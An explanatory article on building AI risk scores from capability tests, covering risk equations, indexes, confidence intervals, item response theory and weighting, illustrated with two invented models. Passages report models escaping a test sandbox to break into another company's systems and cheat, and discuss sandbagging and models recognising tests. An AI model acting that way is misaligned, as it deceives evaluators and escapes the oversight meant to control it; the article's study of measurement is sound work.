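# Computing an AI Risk Score from Capability Measurements

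## What a capability-based risk score is

A capability-based risk score rates how dangerous an AI system is, based on tests of what it can do. A stated calculation combines the test results into a single number or a level such as "low" or "critical". One test might count how many hacking exercises the system completes, and another might check whether it can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. AI companies rely on these scores when deciding which protections a model needs before release, and outside researchers publish them so that people can compare models from different companies.

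Much of the demand for risk scores comes from regulation. The European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 all press developers of the most advanced ("frontier") systems to assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that all three leave the method largely undefined, and that the field has no consensus on the best available method. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also allows results in several forms. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a developer may report a one-word rating, a grid of probability against impact, or a probability distribution. People call all of these risk scores, though they support quite different conclusions.

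### The function and what goes into it

A capability-based risk score is the output of a function f whose main input is a capability vector x. A capability measurement is the result of one test, such as the share of tasks a system completes, and the capability vector lists one system's measurements in a fixed order. The simplest score is f(x). Designers often add information about safeguards and deployment, which makes it f(x, safeguards, deployment). The function can be a plain average, a list of if-then rules or a simulation with dozens of parameters, but it must be explicit enough that two people who start from the same inputs get the same answer.

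Discussions of dangerous AI often conflate several properties, and a risk score is misleading when it measures one but is named after another. *Capability* is what a system can do when a user tries to get it to. *Propensity* is what it tends to do, such as deceiving its users or ignoring the limits of its task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, explains that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, while a misaligned model may be too weak to be dangerous. Dangerous capability and misalignment can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Measuring the models'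 hacking skill would not have shown that they were inclined to do this.

A *safeguard* is a measure that stops people from using a capability to cause harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. *Exposure* covers who can access the system and how many people can. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to use a model's number of users, its "reach", as an indicator of systemic risk. *Harm* is the damage, measured in money, injuries or deaths.

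Capability is the item on this list furthest from harm. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also requires a person who wants to cause it and a target with a weakness. CSIS pictures an attacker on a ladder below a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. A state laboratory or a criminal gang already has many rungs in the form of money, staff, equipment and access, and an AI system adds a few more. Those few rungs can take a well-equipped group through the gate but leave a novice far below it, so one model with one capability vector creates different amounts of risk depending on who uses it.

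In one study that CSIS reports, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants attempted the laboratory work, and access to AI made no significant difference to how many completed the multistage task. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. But anyone who had computed a risk score from the protocol-writing result alone would have badly misjudged what the trial's participants could do in the laboratory.

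The score can also be too low. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) notes that capability tests give lower bounds, because a system may do better for a user with more patience or better tools than the testers had.

### The risk equation

Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be; Ziosi and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the likelihood in two, which for deliberate misuse gives:

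risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals without AI attempt a certain kind of network intrusion 200 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. That makes 10 successes and an expected loss of $4 million a year, which is the baseline risk. After a capable AI model comes on the market, attempts rise to 300 a year and the success rate to 8%, which makes 24 successes and an expected loss of $9.6 million. The $5.6 million difference is the uplift, the increase over the baseline that comes from access to the AI system.

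The higher success rate alone would have added $2.4 million to the expected harm, and the extra attempts alone would have added $2 million. The remaining $1.2 million of the uplift arises only because both changed at once. A hacking test bears most directly on the success rate, so an analyst who used the result to adjust only that factor would have found less than half of the uplift. Murray and colleagues also divide the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, since AI can both draw new people into crime and help existing attackers work faster.

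Murray and colleagues build a scenario model, which describes one route to harm in terms of actors, attempts, steps and damage. They then ask specialists how each number in the model would change with a more capable AI system. They would prefer to write risk directly as a function of capability, but judge this infeasible because the links between the two are too complex.

The equation lacks a baseline for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the threat, because there is no version of the same attack without AI. Its product is also only an average. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean a hundred thefts of $100,000 or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a billion-dollar disaster, and few people would treat those alike. Murray and colleagues therefore also want outputs of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", which require estimating the whole distribution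 of outcomes.

### Index or estimate

A *risk estimate* is a score in real units, such as dollars or deaths per year, and events could show it to be wrong. Many published scores are instead *risk indexes*, which rank systems on an arbitrary scale, such as 0 to 100, and give neither a probability nor an amount of harm.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a live example, the Systemic Risk Index. They ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and show each model's result as a score with a letter grade, where a higher score means a safer model. A slider on the website sets a weight w, which mixes a score for safe behaviour, s, with a measure of general capability, c:

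score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The score counts only behaviour at w = 0 and only lack of capability at w = 1. For example, a strong, well-behaved model might have s = 80 and c = 60, and a weaker, less careful one s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0 the strong model looks safer, by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5 it looks more dangerous, by about 57 to 69. The order flips at a weight of roughly 0.29, and no observation could show which side of 0.29 is right. Emmerson and colleagues are more open about this than the makers of most leaderboards, because they included the slider so that users could see how the ranking depends on the weight.

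An index can rank systems by risk, provided that it tracks expected harm, which has to be argued separately. It can't show how many times riskier one system is than another. Suppose higher scores mean more risk, and two systems score 80 and 40. Squaring every score and dividing by 100 keeps all systems in the same order, but these two scores become 64 and 16, so the ratio between them changes from two to four. Indices also can't be added together, so a cyber index of 60 and a biology index of 30 don't give a total risk of 90. Engineers Australia, the engineers' professional body, likewise warns that semi-quantitative risk ratings are useful only for comparing risks measured by the same method, and that combining risks requires quantitative methods.

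The difference between an estimate and an index matters most when comparing a score with a tolerance limit. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to about once in 114,000 aircraft-years. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An estimate can be compared with figures like these, unlike an index of 70. A committee can still set a limit at 70 and act on it, but justifying that limit requires some view about how much harm systems above it would do.

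Later data can also show that an estimate is wrong. If a model of cybercrime predicts that AI will raise damage tenfold, and consistently collected yearly figures stay flat, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. They add that data on harm traceable to AI is still scarce, so most estimates are hard to test for now.

An estimate is not always a better choice than an index. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Expressing the number in dollars makes this worse, because multiplying an index by some average loss yields a figure no better founded than the index. For risks where the error bars on a quantitative estimate would be unacceptably wide, Caputo and colleagues recommend describing representative scenarios, and using capability levels alone only where scenarios fail too. It is reasonable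 to publish an index that is labeled as one, but it is hard to get readers to treat it that way. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users of their site, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. This was a small convenience sample of users reporting on their own understanding, so the true figures may be lower.

### What people use the scores for

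The least demanding use is to compare models, for which an index is enough. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, and the safeguards and users are much the same, it probably adds no more risk than the old one.

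Scores also trigger safeguards. Company safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one must get extra protection. A later report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) defines an "enabling capability threshold" by what a model could make possible if the developer released it without additional safeguards. When f is used as a trigger, it should likewise depend on x alone. If f gave credit for safeguards, a dangerous model with good refusal training would score low and seem to need no protection, including the refusal training.

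Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, by contrast, requires including the safeguards and the deployment, because the score must reflect how much harm to expect with them in place. Caputo and colleagues propose tiers of expected harm, each with responses fixed in advance. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance not, and a developer who cannot bring a system down to an acceptable tier should not deploy it. The EU Code also asks for a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. They find that companies often leave the margin out. Judging acceptability requires a risk estimate, or at least a careful qualitative substitute, but this use of a score has the weakest evidence behind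 it.

### Two models

Take two invented AI models and three invented tests of skill at attacking computer networks. One test covers gaining access to a network, another covers moving through it from machine to machine, and the last covers raising privileges, which means going from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. Each result runs from 0 to 1. In that order, the capability vectors are:

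| | Gaining access | Moving through | Raising privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose the two models have the same safeguards, price and users, so they differ only in these numbers. Which is riskier?

Which model ranks higher depends on how an attack works and who carries it out, because Model A doesn't match or beat Model B on every test. If it did, almost any sensible f would rank it higher. An amateur who needs the AI system for every step may get stuck at raising privileges with Model A, and do better with Model B, which is mediocre throughout. A gang that already has a specialist in raising privileges would rather have Model A. An attacker who only wants to steal files that ordinary users can open may not need administrator rights. The scores are also less comparable across tests than they look, because 0.6 on a test of easy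 tasks may reflect less skill than 0.1 on a test of hard ones.

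## Choosing the measurements and putting them on common scales

Models A and B each have three test results because the attack they might help with requires three abilities. An analyst has to decide which abilities matter before running any tests, usually by working backwards from the harm.

### From a route to harm to a set of tests

The Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies choose tests. Specialists write out how an attack would unfold and identify its bottlenecks, the abilities that would-be attackers lack and an AI system might supply. Testers then choose or build a test for each bottleneck. The bottlenecks depend on the method of attack, so testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon requires different tests from testing whether it helps someone steal one. If the specialists identify the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help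 attackers in a way that nobody tested.

Most harms can be caused in more than one way. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide from the AI security testing company Irregular, treats each way as a separate set of minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets any one set. For the network attack, one set might contain all three abilities, while the set for stealing only ordinary users' files might leave out raising privileges. Writing down the sets before choosing tests shows which tests are needed, rather than just available.

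Testers usually examine one model at a time, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker can use several. Someone with access to both invented models could use Model A to get into the network and Model B to raise privileges, giving them in effect a capability vector of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

A test's name is weak evidence of what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman at a gym is strong, when the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model may guess the man, but so may a model that reads carelessly. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was more similar to rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Anyone with results from a few dozen models can run the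 same check on a test of a dangerous ability.

Separate tests also don't measure whether a model can carry out the steps in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes results from a simulated network where an attacker has to collect nine pieces of text in order. Models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. But The Decoder reported that in 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations. A long simulation is still worth including alongside the separate tests because it can identify a model that has every skill but can't combine them.

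### From repeated runs to a level

An AI system may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers repeat each task. Irregular turns the repeats into a level in two steps. Testers group the tasks by difficulty and work out the share of successful attempts at each difficulty. They then plot those shares as a curve and read off the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate fixed in advance, such as 10%. Suppose a model gets these results:

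| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 80% | 40% | 15% | 5% |

The curve crosses 10% between difficulties 4 and 5. Linear interpolation between those two points gives a level of 4 + (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 4.5.

With a threshold of 50%, the same model would have a level of 2.75. A low threshold suits an attacker who can easily try again, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. If a single failure would alert the defenders, a higher threshold makes more sense. Either way, the level loses information about the shape of the curve, which Irregular accepts to get one number to act on.

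Each task also needs a difficulty rating. The UK AI Security Institute rates its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice tasks (under a year) to expert tasks (typically over ten years), and by how long a human expert would take. With either method, the step from level 4 to level 5 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. A score of 4.5 therefore means only "somewhere between level 4 and level 5 tasks", and averaging it with levels from other tests assumes more than the data support.

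### Sampling error

If a model succeeds in 4 runs out of 10, its true success rate could easily be 20% or 65%. The Wilson interval gives the plausible range. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 successes in 10 this comes to about 17% to 69%. Forty successes in 100 would narrow it to about 31% to 50%.

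Many published error bars use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the sample being large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on tens of thousands of simulated test results with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The formula fails most badly when a model never succeeds, which is when a safety team would most like to rely on it. After 0 successes in 10 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model certainly can't do the task, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for pass/fail results, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that these do best in small samples.

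Suppose the scores of Models A and B come from ten runs per test. Model A then gained access in 9 runs and Model B in 6, but two equally able models would show a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time. Model A raised privileges in 1 run and Model B in 6, which is better evidence of a real difference, though still borderline.

Levels are subject to the same error. If the model with a level of 4.5 had 20 runs at each difficulty, it succeeded three times at difficulty 4 (15%) and once at difficulty 5 (5%). One fewer success at difficulty 4 would have lowered its level to 4.0, and one more at difficulty 5 would have raised it to 5.0.

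Repeating tasks also gives a more precise measure of performance on those tasks, but only adding tasks gives a more precise measure of the general ability. Suppose a model attempts five tasks ten times each, always solving two of them and never solving the other three. Treating the 20 successes in 50 runs as independent gives an interval of 28% to 54%. But the model has solved only two different tasks out of five, and the interval for that is 12% to 77%.

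### Scaling the results

Once the results are in, they have to go on scales that allow them to be combined. The simplest method is min-max scaling, which places a score x between the lowest and highest scores on record:

scaled score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If three models score 20, 40 and 60, min-max scaling gives the middle one (40 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.5. If a new model then scores 100, the model that scored 40 drops to (40 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.25. Its abilities haven't changed, but its measured capability has halved, and a risk score built on it would fall too. Fixing the range in advance, for instance at 0 to 100, prevents this.

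Standard scores have the same weakness. A model's standard score is its raw score minus the average of all models, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The middle model starts at 0 and falls to about −0.5 when the new model is added. Standard scores also magnify small gaps on tests where all models score about the same. A two-point lead on a test with a standard deviation of one point counts as much as a 60-point lead on a test with a standard deviation of 30. Both methods are fine for comparing a fixed group of models on one day, but they are a poor choice for a score that has to be compared with a safety limit year after year.

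Comparing models with people avoids the drift, because a human baseline doesn't change when a new model comes out. The UK AI Security Institute reports many of its biology and chemistry results this way. Experts averaged 44% on its questions about fixing failed biology experiments, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. A human baseline is also more closely related to risk than a rank among models. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out danger, because if novices using a model still do much worse than experts on a key task, that task is probably still a bottleneck.

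The drawback of comparing scores with a human baseline is that the result depends on which people took the test, how long they had, what they could look up and whether they were paid to try hard. The highest possible result also differs between tests. A perfect score is 163% above the baseline on a test where experts average 38%, but only 56% above it on one where they average 64%, so these percentages can't simply be averaged.

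### Item response theory and the Epoch index

None of these methods allows for some tests being harder than others. Item response theory does. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

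score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how fast the score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

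Models that have taken more than one test link the tests together. For example, suppose every slope is 1 and one model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. The formula places the model 2 units above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test is 2 units harder. A second model has taken only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that test and therefore 3 units above the easy one. Its expected score on the easy test is 95%.

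With real data the links conflict, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It minimised the squared gap between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once, so each model's index comes with a 90% interval. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because a score near 0 or 1 gives little information about how far the model is from the test's difficulty.

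The scale is a convention. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match, would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The essay *General capability* compares the result to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, and argues that the modelling assumptions determine the spacing. This seems right, and it means that a 10-point rise in the index doesn't correspond to a fixed change in risk. Ho and colleagues did find that capability on their scale is a fairly good predictor of the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time (R² = 0.85 on a logarithmic scale). The index is therefore related to something outside the tests, though task length doesn't measure harm.

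A general index is also too broad to measure hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes narrower versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 for the cyber version.

Difficulty can change the picture of Models A and B completely. With every slope set to 1, a score of 0.9 places a model 2.2 units above a test's difficulty, 0.6 places it 0.4 above, and 0.1 places it 2.2 below. Suppose the tests of gaining access and moving through have a difficulty of 0, and the test of raising privileges has a difficulty of 3. The abilities are then:

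| | Gaining access | Moving through | Raising privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

Model B previously looked mediocre at every skill, but now looks especially strong at privilege escalation. Model A is still weaker than Model B at that skill, but no longer looks extremely weak.

The 3 can't be worked out from the models' scores alone. If nearly every model does badly at raising privileges, the test may be hard or the models may be bad at the skill, and the scores fit both explanations. In a fit that gives each model a single ability, low scores from nearly every model can only mean that the test is hard. For a related reason, Epoch AI warns that its domain versions can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. Settling the question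 takes outside evidence, such as the results of human specialists on all three tests. If the tests are equally hard, the raw scores of Models A and B can be used.

### Scores that mislead

Scaling can't repair a bad measurement. One common fault is saturation, where a test no longer separates the best models. The sign is a cluster of top scores near the ceiling with gaps smaller than the measurement error. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into an index:

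S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

An S near 1 means the gap could be noise. In the study, 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (S of at least 0.7). Older and smaller tests were more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

The count of 29 depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. On a 400-question test where the top five models score between 92% and 95%, this gives an index S of 0.86. The ordinary standard error would give 0.05, which counts as low. When they used the ordinary standard error instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The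 index is therefore better for deciding which test to replace first than for deciding whether a particular test needs replacing.

Some tests that matter for risk are already saturated. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 saturated the UK institute's set of hacking tasks in 2026, and The Decoder reports that their true level is very uncertain as a result. Developers respond by moving to harder tests, and Anthropic now reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, among others. Until a harder test is available, the calculation should treat a saturated score as a lower bound on capability. Item response theory needs particular care here because, in its units, a gain from 98% to 99%, which a couple of wrongly marked questions could produce, is as large as a gain from 50% to 67%.

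Leaked test questions inflate scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects, and most developers used to report their results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its own. Its researchers had GPT-5 question three leading models about each task, and all three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Another sign of leakage was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in one case after recalling a detail from the software's release notes that the task never mentioned.

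The same test also had faults that pushed scores down. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole set, so a model with no leaked knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. The flaws do not necessarily cancel out the effect of leaked knowledge on scores.

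Weak prompting or tools also make a score too low. Much of a model's performance depends on its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools and lets it work in steps. Two weeks of work on prompts and tools raised one leading model's success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points and cut the computing needed for a 25% success rate by about 87%. Scores that are still rising when the testers run out of time are a sign of this problem. How much work testers should put into prompts and tools depends on the attacker in the scenario, since a state agency will put more work into its tools than an amateur will.

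A model that refuses a question can look unable to answer it. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers keep versions of their models with fewer restrictions so that they can test what the models can do. Outside testers often don't have such versions. When they tested Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic's filters stopped some questions from reaching the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered these questions instead and only a separate log recorded the switch, while testers who connected directly got a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8. Counting it as a failure makes the capability score partly a measure of the safeguard, and sending the question on produces a combined score for two models. Anyone building a risk score from published results needs to know which choice each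 tester made.

A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, but as of October 2025 it had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted. Monitors that read a model's output and detectors that examine its internal activity both lost accuracy on a larger model doing a complex task, partly because deliberate failures resemble honest mistakes. Models have since become better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. One simple check is to look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks and passes harder ones of the same kind. A model that sandbags carefully would avoid such patterns, so their absence is only mildly reassuring.

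### Missing results

Published tables of scores have many gaps, which aren't random. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models no longer report results on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the best models score close to the maximum. Counting missing scores as zeros would rank some of the strongest models below much weaker ones.

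Filling a gap from similar models is better, but it assumes that the model has no unusual strengths or weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* filled gaps this way for a statistical analysis, estimating each missing score from the five nearest neighbours. Suppose nobody had run the test of raising privileges on Model A. Its neighbours would be models that score about 0.9 on the other two tests, so the estimate for this one would probably be about 0.9 too, when the true score is 0.1. It is safer to run the whole calculation twice, once with 0 in the gap and once with 1. If both results lead to the same decision, the gap doesn't matter. Otherwise, someone should run the test.

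### Many tests, one ability

A score built on thirty tests may contain far fewer than thirty independent pieces of information. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Correlations were only slightly higher between tests in the same category (0.79) than between tests in different categories (0.68). In the analysis that filled in missing scores, a single component accounted for about half of the variation.

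Desai and colleagues also found that the rankings of models from knowledge tests matched those from reasoning tests about as closely as they matched each other. Whether two tests both used an AI model as the grader predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Adding five biology tests to a risk score may therefore add five more measurements of general ability, or of how well models' answers suit an automated grader. Part of the weight assigned to biology would then go to those instead.

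Scores on different tests move together, but whether one good test can safely replace the rest depends on why they do. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One underlying ability may raise all the scores, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. There isn't yet enough data to tell which is right, but there are signs of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves interpreting images. If the second explanation is right, a developer could build a model that is far better at hacking than its general scores suggest, and a risk score without a hacking test would understate the risk from that model.

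## Combining the measurements by formula or by rule

Model A scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three tests of attacking a network, and Model B scored 0.6 on all three. An analyst can turn each model's results into one score with a formula, such as an average, or with a rule, such as "dangerous if every result is at least 0.5". The methods differ mainly in how much a high result on one test makes up for a low result on another, which is called compensation.

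### Means, minimum and maximum

Call the results x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and give each a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The usual formulas are:

- Weighted arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Weighted geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- Minimum: the lowest result
- Maximum: the highest result

With equal weights, the two models come out like this:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Maximum |
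|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.633 | 0.433 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on any test cancels a loss of 0.1 on any other, however low that other result already is. This is reasonable for abilities that can replace each other, such as two ways of getting a password, but hard to defend for steps that an attack can't skip. Great skill at gaining access doesn't help an amateur who is stuck at raising privileges.

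The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so a low result lowers the score a lot. Raising Model A's worst result from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift its score from 0.433 to 0.545, but raising its result for gaining access from 0.9 to 1.0 would lift it only to 0.448. A zero on any test makes the score zero. With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks models in the same order as the product of their results. If each result were the chance of succeeding at one step, and the steps were independent, that product would be the chance of completing them all.

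If the risk score is the minimum of the measurements, a high score on one ability cannot offset a low score on another. This is appropriate when an attacker needs the AI system for every step and has no other way past the hardest one. Using the maximum assumes that a single strong ability is enough to cause the harm.

All four belong to one family, the power means. With equal weights, the formula is:

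M = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. It approaches the minimum as p becomes very negative and the maximum as p becomes very large. Models A and B get the same score when p is about 0.79. The test results can't show which p is right, so the choice has to be based on an account of how the attack works.

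The scale matters as much as the formula. If the test of raising privileges is 3 units harder than the others, item response theory puts Model A's abilities at 2.2, 2.2 and 0.8 and Model B's at 0.4, 0.4 and 3.4. The minimum now ranks Model A higher and the maximum ranks Model B higher, the opposite of their rankings with the raw scores. The geometric mean makes no sense here because the scale has an arbitrary zero and abilities can be negative.

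Sampling error also affects some formulas more than others. Model A raised privileges in one run out of ten, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from about 2% to 40%. If its other two results stay fixed, its arithmetic mean over that range goes from 0.61 to 0.73, always above Model B's 0.6. Its geometric mean goes from 0.24 to 0.69, so it could be well below Model B or somewhat above it. The minimum is biased downward as well as noisy. If a model's true success rate is 60% on all three tests, with ten runs of each, the lowest of its three results will average about 0.47, because the minimum selects whichever result came out lowest by chance. The highest will average about 0.73, and both biases grow as more tests are added.

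### Where weights come from

Suppose the test of raising privileges has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally. Model A's arithmetic mean is then 0.9 − 0.8w, while Model B's is 0.6 whatever the weights. Model A scores higher as long as w is below 0.375. With equal weights, w is 0.333, so a fairly small change of opinion about how much raising privileges matters would reverse the ranking. With the geometric mean, Model A scores higher only while w is below about 0.185.

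A weight is an exchange rate between two scales, though people tend to read it as the importance of an ability. Rescaling a test changes that rate. Min-max scaling across just these two models turns Model A's results into 1, 1 and 0 and Model B's into 0, 0 and 1, and Model A then leads until w reaches 0.5. So asking a specialist how important the ability to raise privileges is doesn't produce a usable weight. It's better to ask how much risk a move from the bottom to the top of that test's scale would add, compared with the same move on another test. Decision analysts call the answers swing weights.

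Weighting every test equally favors the abilities that happen to have the most tests. A committee can choose weights deliberately, but nesting them can hide how much each measurement counts toward the total. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) is part of a scorecard that grades AI companies, rather than models, on how they manage risk. Identifying risks makes up 25% of the grade, and searching for unknown risks makes up 20% of that. Outside testers account for 30% of the search score, and their expertise makes up 33% of that. Multiplying these gives about 0.5%, so a company whose outside testers knew nothing about the subject would lose about half a point out of 100. I doubt a committee would have chosen such a low weight if asked for it directly.

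Another option is to set the weights statistically, for example by giving the most weight to the tests that best track the variation all the tests share. For AI models, that shared variation is mostly general ability. A hacking test on which models depart from their general ranking would therefore get little weight, though it may be the most informative test. It would be best to choose weights so that the score predicts recorded harms. Credit scores work roughly this way, but there are still too few recorded harms traceable to AI to do this for AI models.

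Averaging correlated tests can count one ability twice. If an analyst adds a second test of raising privileges, and both models score the same on it as on the first, Model A's arithmetic mean falls to 0.5 and Model B takes the lead. Adding a second test of gaining access instead would widen Model A's lead from 0.03 to 0.1. Neither addition provides new information about the models. The usual remedy is to average the tests of each ability first and then combine the abilities. This requires knowing which tests measure the same ability, and Desai and colleagues' comparison of benchmark rankings suggests that test names don't reliably show this.

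A high correlation between two tests isn't always a reason to merge them. If an attack requires both gaining access and moving through the network, both tests belong in the calculation, even if nearly every model that is good at one is good at the other. The second test is useful for the few models that are good at only one.

### Rules for routes to harm

A rule uses conditions instead of an average. Irregular defines a set of minimum requirements for each route to harm. It joins the requirements within a set with AND and the sets with OR, so a model qualifies if it reaches every threshold in at least one set.

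Suppose a developer rates a model "critical" if it qualifies for taking over the network, which requires all three abilities. A model that qualifies only for stealing ordinary users' files, which doesn't require raising privileges, is rated "high". With every threshold at 0.5, Model A is high and Model B is critical. With every threshold at 0.7, Model A is still high, but Model B gets neither rating. Rules don't need weights, but the choice of thresholds affects the rating just as much as the choice of weights affects a score.

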